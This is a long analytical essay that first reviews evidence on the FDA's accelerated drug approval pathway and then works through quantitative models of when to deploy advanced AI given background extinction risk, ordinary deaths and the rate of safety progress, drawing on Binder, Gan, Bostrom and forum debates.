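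Selection is a bigger problem in *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*. It credits early access with more than 85,000 extra years without cancer progression among 233,305 breast cancer patients, but it counts only drugs that the FDA later converted to regular approval. Because it leaves out the drugs that failed, it can show how much good the successful ones did but not whether accelerated approval was worth the risk overall.

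*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared accelerated-approval drugs with existing treatments among patients in ordinary care, and most of the accelerated-approval drugs did better. But three of the four authors work for the drug company Genentech, and the patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, so those who got the new drugs may have been healthier or had better doctors to begin with.

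### Four cases

HIV drugs are the standard success story. HemOnc Today's *FDA's accelerated approval program* (2021) describes surrogate endpoints as crucial in making them available. The first ones were not very good, and ddI had only a modest benefit by itself. The large gains came with protease inhibitors, the first of which received accelerated approval in December 1995. Patients who took them together with the older drugs could suppress the virus for years, and US deaths from AIDS fell by more than 40 percent between 1996 and 1997. Most of the early drugs' value came from these combinations, so someone who judged the drugs in 1995, before the combinations existed, would have missed it.

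Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, worked from the start. The FDA approved it in May 2001 because it cleared leukaemia cells from most patients' blood. Imatinib blocks the abnormal protein that drives the disease, so clearing those cells was a surrogate endpoint closely tied to the cause of death. Naci and colleagues cite it as a drug for which earlier access brought substantial survival gains. Many patients now live about as long as people without the disease.

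Zepzelca (lurbinectedin) shows that promising results on a surrogate measure may not lead to longer survival. In June 2020, the FDA approved it for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, based on how often it shrank tumours and how long the shrinkage lasted. Its confirmatory trial, LAGOON, enrolled 724 people. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone, 10.7 months on older chemotherapy, and 10.9 months on a lower dose of Zepzelca combined with one of the older drugs.

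If the death rate stays constant over time, as the Medicare study assumed, a two-month difference in median survival means that the average patient on Zepzelca alone lost nearly three months of life. The difference could be partly due to chance. Zepzelca was also easier to tolerate, with treatment causing serious side effects in 35 percent of patients who took it alone, compared with 64 percent of those on the older chemotherapy. Some patients might reasonably accept a somewhat shorter life in exchange for a lower risk of side effects. But doctors had prescribed the drug for six years without knowing that patients might face this trade-off.

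The FDA withdrew this approval on 30 September 2026, less than four months after the manufacturer, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced the results. So most of the delay came from the trial, not from the FDA's response to it. A separate trial supported another use of Zepzelca, as maintenance treatment in combination with the immune therapy Tecentriq, and the drug remains on the market for that use.

The FDA approved aducanumab (Aduhelm), the Alzheimer's drug that helped prompt the 2022 reforms, in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen's two large trials had given conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' mental decline. In 2024 Biogen gave up on the drug and stopped the confirmatory trial before it could settle the question. In one respect this is a worse outcome than Zepzelca's, because future patients didn't learn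 whether the drug worked.

### Late trials and slow withdrawals

Many confirmatory trials start late or run late. NPR (2022) analysed 30 years of government data and found that 42 percent of the confirmatory studies then outstanding (50 studies) had begun more than a year after approval or hadn't begun at all. Nineteen had not started after three years or more.

RAPS reported on a study by Deshmukh and colleagues of 177 follow-up trials for 140 indications that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2021. Companies missed the due date for 54 percent of the trials. SciTechDaily describes an extreme case in which the painkiller celecoxib received accelerated approval in 1999 for an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer. Twelve years later, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw that approval because nobody had done the required trials.

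The FDA also orders further safety studies of drugs and devices that it approves by ordinary routes, and these can run late too. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026), a KFF Health News investigation, describes the case of Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. FDA experts had argued against approving it, partly because there was little safety data. The agency approved it anyway in 2021 and required a long-term safety study of 300 patients. By the autumn of 2025, the study had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug, which was one of the harms the study was supposed to investigate. Hilzenrath found hundreds of follow-up studies behind schedule in FDA records.

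Companies eventually completed the follow-up work for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that required it, according to a study in *JAMA Network Open* reported by RAPS. This is consistent with the KFF investigation, since a study can be completed several years late. Late results are not much more useful than no results to patients who take the drug in the meantime.

The FDA has become faster at removing failed cancer drugs. Liu and colleagues found that between 2013 and 2017, the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, while the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* also found notable progress in how promptly the FDA and companies act after approval. But Cliff, one of Liu's co-authors, told the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) that the FDA gives up significant leverage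 once it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* explains that it is then harder to make a company finish further trials or to withdraw the drug.

Drugs that help patients tend to receive full approval sooner. Among the 102 conversions from accelerated to full approval that Tibau and colleagues studied, the median time to full approval was 2.15 years for drugs that lengthened survival and 3.70 years for the others. This is to be expected, because a trial needs to record fewer deaths to detect a large benefit, and a company with good results has a strong incentive to move quickly. Starting the confirmatory trial early also seems to help. The median was 2.78 years if the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.59 years if not.

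The longer a drug waits for full approval, the less likely it is to lengthen survival. Three-quarters of the drugs that lengthened survival had full approval within about 3.4 years, when more than half of the others were still waiting. So among the drugs still waiting at that point, no more than about one in five went on to show a survival benefit, compared with one in three at the start. In Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), Tibau notes that most confirmatory trials still rely on surrogate endpoints, so even a prompt trial may not show whether a drug helps patients.

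The same pattern means that more early patients take the worse drugs, because good drugs leave the early-access period sooner. In three of the six breast cancer indications in the Medicare study, the drug lengthened survival, a better record than average. But those three spent an average of 16 months in the early-access period, compared with 36 for the other three. Most of the early patients took drugs that didn't lengthen survival, and 31,245 people gained only 1,648 life-years, an average of less than three weeks each.

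### Would stricter selection have kept the gains?

Supporters of accelerated approval can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that the benefits of a few very good drugs have more than outweighed the failures of the many disappointing ones. In its commentary, the National Pharmaceutical Council stresses that far more patients took drugs that the FDA went on to approve fully than took drugs it later withdrew. In the Medicare study, the ratio was nearly five to one. Patients gained several months of life on average, even counting those whose drugs didn't extend their lives.

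Supporters can also argue that nobody knew in advance which drugs would succeed. Pembrolizumab was a great success in lung cancer, but its confirmatory trial in advanced bladder cancer failed, though the FDA converted that approval to a full one anyway. If the same drug can succeed in one cancer and fail in another, a regulator that wants the successes early has to accept some failures.

Critics reply that the FDA could have avoided many of the failures. Medicare spent $11.9 billion of the extra $20.1 billion on indications with no survival benefit, money that could have paid for treatments that worked. Naci and colleagues want the FDA to accept only surrogates strongly and reliably linked to survival, and to require survival data from confirmatory trials whenever feasible. But according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, tumour response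 has become the most common surrogate behind cancer approvals in the last decade, although it predicts survival less well than the time before the cancer progresses. Michigan Public (2019) reported an older study in which only six of 59 cancer drugs that the FDA first approved on tumour response later won regular approval for lengthening survival.

Keeping only the best three approvals in the Medicare study would have preserved more than two-thirds of the life-years, but choosing those three requires hindsight. Tibau and colleagues' data allow a more realistic test of stricter selection. They scored the evidence for each drug at the time of accelerated approval on a European scale of clinical benefit, and 62 of 101 drugs scored low. They then scored the confirmatory trials on the same scale, and 75 of 98 scored intermediate or high. Even if every drug with a good early score also did well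 later, a rule that rejected low scorers would have delayed at least 35 drugs that went on to do well.

Early scores had some predictive value, since low-scoring drugs took longer to reach full approval. But about two-thirds of the early trials had no control group, which makes a large benefit hard to demonstrate even if the drug has one. The sample also leaves out withdrawn drugs, so it shows what would have been lost under a stricter rule, but not how many failures the rule would have prevented.

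The case for correcting mistakes faster is stronger. When Naci and colleagues limited each early-access period in their analysis to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost of a life-year fell by about a third, to roughly $179,000. A deadline would mainly affect the weaker drugs, because confirmatory trials tend to finish sooner for drugs that lengthen survival. It would also let the FDA keep approving drugs like pembrolizumab early. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, its manufacturer, Merck, says that accelerated approval brought it to patients about three years sooner. A deadline works only if the regulator can take a failed drug off the market, so it would not help with irreversible decisions.

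Cancer patients differ over this trade-off, as the heart-failure patients did. In research that Naci and colleagues cite, many patients strongly wanted to know that a drug would improve their chance of survival, and some would wait longer to find out. Clear labelling would help each patient choose, but FDA labels often don't explain how uncertain the benefit is.

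## How much deployment risk can background extinction risk justify?

If the only background risk that counts is extinction from non-AI causes, it usually justifies only a fairly small deployment risk. Suppose that those causes have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and that deployment risk falls by about a tenth each year while developers wait. Then it is best to deploy once deployment risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If the background risk is ten times as high, the threshold is about 9 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the answer can be very different if safety research makes little progress.

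A developer deciding when to deploy advanced AI faces a choice like that of a drug regulator, who can approve a drug now or wait for a better trial. But the regulator only learns more about the same drug by waiting, while the developer can also use the time to make the AI safer.

### Deriving the threshold

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a very simple model of this choice, which Bostrom describes as trading accumulated state risk against a single transition risk. Humanity can deploy a superintelligent AI whenever it likes. If deployment succeeds, humanity is permanently safe, and if it fails, everyone dies. The only goal is to maximise the chance of success, so ordinary deaths and the benefits of having AI a few years earlier don't count.

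Let b be the hazard rate of extinction from non-AI causes. The chance that humanity survives until year t is e⁻ᵇᵗ. Let P be the deployment risk, and r the rate of safety progress, so that a risk that starts at P₀ falls to P₀e⁻ʳᵗ after t years. To succeed, humanity has to survive the wait and then deploy safely, which has a probability of

e⁻ᵇᵗ × (1 − P).

Waiting a little longer changes this probability in two ways. Deployment risk falls at a rate of rP a year, which helps. But humanity may die out in the meantime, at a rate of b a year. That only makes a difference if deployment would have succeeded, so the cost is b(1 − P). Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

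rP > b(1 − P), or equivalently P > b/(b + r).

The acceptable-risk threshold is b/(b + r). Developers should wait while deployment risk is above it and deploy when the risk is below it. Above the threshold, another year's delay cuts deployment risk by more than the background risk it adds.

Bostrom summarises the condition as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" there means the chance that deployment succeeds, 1 − P. The condition is therefore different from r = b, which would mean waiting as long as research reduced deployment risk by more than 0.1 percent a year, however small the remaining risk.

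### How long to wait

With r at 10 percent a year and b at 0.1 percent, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or 0.99 percent. With b at 1 percent, it is 0.01/0.11, or 9.1 percent. If deployment risk starts above the threshold, the best wait is

(1/r) × ln(P₀ ÷ threshold) years.

Starting from a deployment risk of 20 percent, that is about 30 years in the first case and 8 in the second. (These figures treat r as a continuous rate, so the risk falls by 9.5 percent over a full year. If it fell by exactly 10 percent, the thresholds would be 0.94 and 8.7 percent, and the waits about 29 and 8 years.)

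| Rate of safety progress (r) | Threshold if b = 0.1% | Wait from 20% | Threshold if b = 1% | Wait from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 4.8% | 72 years | 33% | None |
| 10% a year | 1.0% | 30 years | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 50% a year | 0.2% | 9 years | 2.0% | 5 years |

Faster safety progress always lowers the threshold, but it doesn't always lengthen the wait. When b is 1 percent, the wait is longest at the middle of the three rates of progress. If research is very slow, waiting improves safety too little to justify the extra exposure to background risk, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. Bostrom finds the same pattern when he counts years of life for existing people.

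Waiting 30 years in the low-risk case raises the chance of success from 80 to 96 percent, and any wait between 20 and 40 years comes within a percentage point of the best result. Waiting helps much less in the high-risk case, where a wait of eight years raises the chance of success from 80 to 84 percent.

Getting b wrong is more serious. Suppose developers wait 30 years because they think b is 0.1 percent, but it is really 1 percent. Their chance of success is about 73 percent, which is worse than if they had deployed at once. If they make the opposite mistake, and wait only eight years because they think b is 1 percent when it is really 0.1 percent, their chance of success is 90 percent when it could have been 96 percent. So the argument depends heavily on the size of the non-AI risks, even though all the values of b here are small.

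Waiting 30 years also assumes that nobody else deploys first. If a rival will deploy within a year or two anyway, the calculation is quite different.

On the impersonal view, waits of several decades aren't absurd. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity if they reduce existential risk. But another early work, *Differential technological development: some early thinking*, applied a simple model to a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk at Oxford, and found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's net exposure to the most extreme risks. Both results can be right, depending on how much safety work would be lost if AI arrived earlier.

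### The rate of safety progress

When the background risk b is much smaller than the rate of safety progress r, the threshold is roughly b/r. Halving the rate of safety progress therefore raises the acceptable risk about as much as doubling the background risk does. Some background risks can be estimated from historical records, but Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

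In Gan's own scenario, safety research reduces hazard much faster than 10 percent a year. Gan starts from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that racing at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and that a system of independent risk assessment could reduce this to about 40 percent. Gan treats the second case as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, or about 64 percent over a year.

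If deployment risk fell that quickly in Binder's model, the threshold with b at 0.1 percent would be about 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Deployment risk would fall from 20 percent to that threshold in only about five years. The estimate rests on one group's judgments and on Gan's assumption about what they mean, so it isn't good evidence that research is this productive. But the 10 percent figure has no better support, and choosing between them changes the acceptable risk tenfold.

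Gan also derives a more general version of the condition for waiting, which the paper identifies with Binder's and Bostrom's. A month's delay is worth

(safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still.

In Gan's scenario, the risk of waiting comes from AI systems already in use, not from wars or pandemics. At the start, a month's pause does about 50 times as much good as harm. By month 16 of an 18-month race, the harm is larger, because the existing system has become dangerous and there is little future danger left for new knowledge to prevent. A pause that leaves a dangerous system running may therefore do more harm than good, even if non-AI risks are negligible.

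Uncertainty about r also matters, and using its average can give the wrong answer. Suppose there is an even chance that deployment risk falls by 20 percent a year and that it doesn't fall at all. The average is 10 percent a year. But because research may achieve nothing, the expected deployment risk never falls below half its initial level. If deployment risk starts at 20 percent and b is 0.1 percent, the best plan is to wait about 15 years and deploy at an expected risk of 10.4 percent. If r were known to be 10 percent, the best plan would be to wait 30 years and deploy at a risk of 1 percent.

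This example assumes that developers never find out which case they are in. If they learn that research works, they should continue it until the risk is far lower. But if they learn that it doesn't work, Binder's model implies that they should deploy immediately at a risk of 20 percent. That is a strange response to discovering that a problem is harder than expected, and it comes from the assumption that the background hazard lasts forever.

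### If AI removes only some of the background risk

Binder's model assumes that a successful deployment ends all extinction risk. More realistically, it might reduce the hazard rate from b₀ to a lower level b₁. Humanity will then die out eventually whatever it does, so maximising the chance of surviving forever no longer makes sense. A natural replacement is to maximise humanity's expected survival time.

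Bostrom's paper solves this problem for individual people, using their chance of dying each year. The same algebra applies to humanity as a whole. With a constant hazard rate, the expected survival time is one divided by the rate, so a successful deployment is worth 1/b₁ years. A year's delay adds rP/b₁ years by making deployment safer and loses b₀(1 − P)/b₁ years through background risk. Humanity also gets to live through the year of the delay itself, which adds one more year. Putting these together, waiting is worthwhile if

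P > (b₀ − b₁)/(b₀ + r).

If b₁ is zero, this is Binder's threshold. Otherwise, it is Binder's threshold multiplied by the share of background risk that AI removes. With b₀ at 0.1 percent and r at 10 percent, an AI that halves the background risk justifies a deployment risk of up to about 0.5 percent, and one that removes a tenth of it justifies up to about 0.1 percent. So someone arguing for deployment has to show both that the world is dangerous and that AI would make it much less dangerous.

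The rate after deployment, b₁, has to include any continuing danger from the AI itself, since a system that behaves well in its first year could still cause a disaster in its tenth. Gan models both the danger of advancing to a more capable system and the danger of each month of operating it. If AI eliminates every other extinction risk but adds 0.02 percent a year of its own, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.79 percent. If it adds more than 0.1 percent a year, the world is more dangerous than before, and no deployment risk is acceptable.

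### Cases where the rule gives odd answers

If there is no safety progress, r is zero and Binder's threshold is b/b, or 100 percent. Even an AI with a 99 percent chance of killing everyone would then be worth deploying, because a constant hazard makes extinction eventually certain, and a 1 percent chance of escape is better than none.

The same conclusion follows if the background hazard is one in a million per year. Humanity could then expect to last a million years without AI, and Binder's goal gives those years no value. This is a good reason to reject the goal in extreme cases. The objection is weaker when the waits are short and the thresholds low, because the quality of the years before deployment then makes little difference.

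Counting expected survival time helps a little. With no safety progress, the threshold becomes 1 − b₁/b₀, so an AI that would halve the hazard justifies a deployment risk of up to 50 percent. At that limit, humanity would have an even chance of doubling its expected survival time or going extinct. Many people would refuse that bet, and could do so reasonably. They may value the next thousand years more than the thousand after that, or distrust any estimate of b₀ over such a long period.

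The assumption of a constant hazard is doubtful, because humanity might make itself safer in other ways, for example by getting rid of nuclear weapons or becoming much better at stopping pandemics. Suppose that all future extinction risk from non-AI causes adds up to 5 percent, so that humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving if it never deploys advanced AI. A deployment risk above 5 percent would make its chances worse, even if the AI then removed every other danger. If the AI removed only half of the non-AI risk, the highest acceptable deployment risk would be about 2.6 percent.

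McAleese's rule of thumb, which compares the risk from AI with the sum of all other risks, gives a useful upper limit on the risk anyone should accept. The best threshold may be much lower if waiting would make deployment safer.

If the total background risk is only 5 percent, humanity can wait a very long time for a safer AI system, provided that research keeps making progress and the pause eventually ends. Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent. If that meant losing most of what humanity could achieve, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. That is a reason to deploy eventually, but it doesn't justify accepting a risk above 5 percent now.

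Looking only one year ahead can also mislead when background risk changes over time. Suppose background risk is 1 percent a year now but falls by 20 percent a year, for a total of about 5 percent over all future years. Deployment risk starts at 7 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. It is below today's threshold of 9.1 percent, which suggests deploying immediately, with a 93 percent chance of success. Waiting five years would be slightly worse, at 92.8 percent. But waiting 30 years would be better, at 94.8 percent, because most of the background risk would pass early on while deployment kept getting safer.

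A rising hazard has the opposite effect. Bostrom expects background existential risk to increase as other powerful technologies arrive. If b were going to jump from 0.1 to 1 percent in ten years, developers facing a 20 percent deployment risk today should wait ten years, not 30. By then the deployment risk would have fallen to 7.4 percent, below the new threshold of 9.1 percent.

### How much risk is a year's delay worth?

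In online debates about pausing AI, people often ask how much extra extinction risk, c, someone would accept to have AI one year sooner. Someone who accepts c should wait as long as another year's delay would reduce deployment risk, P, by more than c. If each year's delay reduces P by a fraction r, they should deploy when P falls to c/r. If extinction is the only background risk that counts, and its annual probability is b, then c is b(1 − P), which is close to b when P is small.

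In one exchange, a participant put the acceptable risk of extinction at 0.1 percent for each year of delay avoided, taking everything into account. If the only harm from delay were people dying of ordinary causes, the same participant would accept only 0.002 percent. Another guessed that society would endorse something closer to 0.01 percent, and doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1 percent chance of extinction to get AGI a year sooner. A third thought the common-sense figure was nearer to 1 percent. The table shows what these figures imply if deployment risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

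| Extra risk accepted to save a year (c) | Deploy when risk falls to | Wait from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 7 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years |
| 0.002% | 0.02% | 69 years |

The highest figure is 500 times the lowest, but the waits they support differ only tenfold. This is because each further reduction in risk takes as long as the one before and brings at most a tenth of the benefit. All four figures support waiting at least seven years if safety progress is this fast.

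The reasoning behind the 0.1 percent figure shows that background risks can matter without killing everyone. The participant imagined a government already taking strong action on AI safety and put the chance of a serious shock, such as a nuclear war or a catastrophic pandemic, at around 1 percent a year. People might survive the shock but build AI under much worse conditions. If such a shock would raise deployment risk by ten percentage points, a 1 percent annual chance of one adds 0.1 percentage points of risk for each year of delay. This is a sensible extension of Binder's model, but it makes b harder to estimate because it requires guessing how a damaged world would handle AI.

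The defender of a figure near 1 percent argued that societies spend enormous sums on healthcare and medical research and very little on preventing extinction, which suggested that they care most about people alive now. The other participant replied that people also spend little on defeating ageing. This participant got back to roughly 0.1 percent by taking the chance that an American in their thirties dies in a given year, about 0.25 percent, and halving it to allow for people caring more about their children. Neither argument is very persuasive, because spending depends on what people think money can achieve as well as on what they value, and hardly anyone has had the chance to buy a lower risk of extinction.

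A critic of the 1 percent figure argued that, if people applied it consistently, it would more likely than not cause humanity's extinction within 100 years. A 1 percent risk every year does compound to about 63 percent over a century, but only if humanity keeps taking the gamble. As another participant replied, deploying advanced AI may be a single decision with no similar trade-offs afterwards. In the example in the table, someone who uses the 1 percent figure takes a single 10 percent risk after seven years. The critic's conclusion would hold if safety progress were slow and steady. Suppose that deployment risk starts at 90 percent and falls by 0.9 percentage points with each year of delay. Under the 1 percent rule, no single year of waiting is worthwhile, so humanity should accept the 90 percent risk at once, even though waiting 100 years would remove it entirely.

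Repeated gambles are a real problem if developers release a long series of increasingly capable systems. In *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing AI?*, a forum discussion, one person suggests accepting about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new model, and perhaps a little more because AI could help with climate change and nuclear war. The same person then notices that it might take several more models to solve those problems, and that the risks would add up. Ten models at this level would carry a total risk of about 0.1 percent, which is still low. Limits on risk per month can permit much more. The AI Futures Project, for example, has proposed a cap on each company's existential risk, with 1 percent a month as an illustration. Gan calculates that a combined limit of about 4.9 percent a month for three companies, lasting 30 months, would guarantee only that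 the total risk stayed below 77 percent. (The simulated risk is much lower, because the hazard stays well below the limit most of the time.)

Much of the forum dispute was about r. The participant who preferred 0.1 percent thought that a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk from AI. If the risk began at 20 percent, a five-year pause would remove ten percentage points, or two for each year of delay. Even someone who would accept a 1 percent risk to save a year would have reason to favor that pause. The participant who defended 1 percent doubted that even a long delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, in which case a pause would be hard to justify at either figure. Another participant, who was worried about AI risk, said that delaying vastly superhuman AI by about ten years would probably make sense even under the 1 percent rule.

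Extinction risk alone can justify the 1 percent figure only if non-AI causes have about a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. That would mean a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century without advanced AI. Most people who defend figures this high don't believe that, and rely instead on the value of saving people who would otherwise die of old age and disease.

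## What changes if ordinary deaths count as background risk?

Counting ordinary deaths makes a much higher deployment risk acceptable. Suppose safety research cuts deployment risk by about a tenth each year. An extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year from non-AI causes then justifies deploying at a risk of about 1 percent. Bostrom, who counts ordinary deaths and takes the person-affecting view, gets a threshold of 18.6 percent. But his model assumes people die more than three times as fast as they do now. At the actual death rate, the threshold is about 6 percent today, though it rises as people age.

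### Deploying now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between deploying superintelligence immediately and never deploying it. He assumes the average person alive today has 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If deployment succeeds, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, for as long as they live. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If deployment fails, everyone dies immediately.

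With a deployment risk of P, the average person can expect (1 − P) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 years as long as P is below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life after deployment were also twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent.

In reply to a critic on the forum, Bostrom wrote that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows a risk as high as 97 percent to be acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy goes up, and it assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. If only 1 percent of people did, average life expectancy after a success would be about 54 years and the limit would fall to 25 percent, with the other 99 percent taking the risk without benefiting.

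### Waiting for a safer system

Most people who want to slow AI down would rather deploy it later than never, and the timing model adds that option. People have a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year before deployment (1 in 40) and a 0.07 percent chance each year after a success. The threshold formula for extinction risk also works with these death rates. If safety research cuts deployment risk by 10 percent over a full year, which is a continuous rate of 0.1054, people should deploy when the risk falls to

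(0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.1054) ≈ 18.6 percent.

This is far below 97 percent because waiting saves more people than it loses when the risk is high. At a deployment risk of 50 percent, a year's delay lowers the risk by five percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, but half of them would have died anyway in a failed deployment.

The table gives the best delay for several starting risks, recalculated from Bostrom's formula.

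| Safety progress per year | Deploy when risk falls to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

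One figure here differs from Bostrom's published table, which gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year. His formula gives 31.4 years, as a reader who reran the model pointed out on the forum.

If the risk that deployment causes human extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, waiting 9.4 years raises the average person's chance of living to see a successful deployment from 50 to 64 percent. The risk of extinction at that point is still nearly 1 in 5.

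Critics on the forum called the 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily. The exact number hardly matters in the timing model unless the gain in lifespan is small. The threshold with 10 percent progress would be 19.2 percent if a successful deployment made people immortal, but 6.4 percent if life expectancy after deployment were only 60 years.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

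Many people value distant benefits less, even if they are sure to live to enjoy them. Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3 percent a year. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years lived today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The limit in the now-or-never choice falls from 97 to 44 percent. With 10 percent safety progress, the threshold in the timing model falls much less, from 18.6 to 15.1 percent.

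Life might also be better after deployment. If it were twice as good, the threshold with discounting would rise to 24.7 percent, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better years. Further improvements would raise the threshold by less and less, up to a limit of 34 percent if life became infinitely better. In that case people would care only about reaching the new era, so they would still want to wait if waiting improved their chances.

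| Assumptions (10% safety progress) | Deploy when risk falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With discounting and life twice as good | 24.7% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |

Few people would flip a coin to decide whether to double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Bostrom therefore adds some risk aversion, which lengthens the waits in the bottom row by one to two years. The amount, which he takes from health economics studies, is fairly mild. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 39 percent chance of immediate death to double the (discounted) value of the rest of their life. Many people would surely refuse that too, and for them the threshold would be lower.

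### The actual death rate

The most questionable number in the model is the 2.5 percent annual death rate. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left, which would be correct if people were equally likely to die at every age. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, in a world of a little over 8 billion people, implies an annual rate of only about 0.75 percent. That rate is compatible with an average of 40 years left because most deaths happen in old age, so few people alive today will die this year even though most will die within several decades.

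To decide whether to wait one more year, what matters is how many people will die in that year. Each of them loses the chance of a very long life, however old they are. So the current death rate belongs in the formula, and the threshold today is

(0.0075 − 0.0007)/(0.0075 + 0.1054) ≈ 6 percent.

This threshold will rise above 6 percent as the people alive today get older and die at a higher rate. A full model would follow each age group with its own death rate. A rough substitute starts the death rate among people alive today at 0.75 percent and increases it by 3.8 percent a year, which gives them an average of 40 more years of life, as in Bostrom's paper. Their death rate would take about 32 years to reach 2.5 percent. The threshold would be about 9 percent in ten years and 12 percent in twenty.

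| Deployment risk today | Wait with a constant 2.5% death rate | Wait with a rate that starts at 0.75% and rises | Wait with a constant 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 8.4 years | 11.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 14.9 years | 20.1 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 18.2 years | 24.6 years |

(All of these figures assume 10 percent safety progress a year and no discounting.)

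The middle column of waits is the best estimate for people alive today. The last column applies if decision-makers always count whoever is alive at the time, because new births keep the population's death rate low. These estimates can conflict. Starting from a 20 percent risk, people alive today would plan to deploy in 8.4 years, but by then the population would include many young children, and its members would on average do better to wait another three years. Bostrom mentions a similar possibility in a footnote, where successive groups of relatively young and healthy decision-makers keep finding reasons to delay.

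Getting the timing right makes a fairly modest difference to the average living person. If deployment risk starts at 20 percent, waiting 8.4 years instead of eight months raises their chance of living to see a successful deployment from 81 to 85 percent. But the longer wait cuts the risk of human extinction from 18.6 to 8.3 percent.

The correction makes less difference to people who discount the future and expect a much better life after deployment. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after deployment, today's threshold falls from 24.7 to 15.5 percent. If AI would remove a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction from non-AI causes, including that risk has a smaller effect, raising the undiscounted threshold from 6.0 to 6.8 percent.

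### The old, the young and the worst off

Averages hide large differences between people. On Bostrom's assumptions, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that AI would give everyone. Waiting another year doesn't reduce their chance of survival, so if they cared only about their own lifespan, they should want to wait as long as the system was getting any safer, at least until their death rate began to rise. With 10 percent safety progress, the threshold is 32 percent for someone with a 5 percent chance of dying this year and 48 percent for someone with a 10 percent chance.

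People also care about their families. A grandmother might want AI deployed later for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want it deployed sooner for her sake. Bostrom guesses that these preferences roughly cancel out.

Many ethicists think that helping people who are badly off matters more than giving the same benefit to people who are well off. Bostrom argues that this favours earlier deployment. People who are poor or ill have less to lose if deployment fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and those who are old or ill may not live long enough to benefit from a safer system deployed later. People in poorer countries also have fewer years left to wait, on average, than people in rich countries. Their populations are younger, as Bostrom notes, but their life expectancy is much lower.

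This argument depends on who counts as badly off. On one view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. The worst off would then include young people who might not reach 70, and they would want a much later deployment. Bostrom rejects this view, mainly because it seems to confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

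That is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't clearly support deploying AI sooner. Patients who value a year of poor health so highly also have something to lose if deployment fails. And the poor benefit from a success only if they can get the treatments. If rich people got access decades earlier, a policy meant to favour the worst off would make them share the risk without the main benefit.

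### A pause once the system exists

The thresholds so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's multiphase model instead includes the burst of safety progress he expects once AGI exists. In one scenario, AGI is ready now, and deployment risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first three or four months of a pause, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

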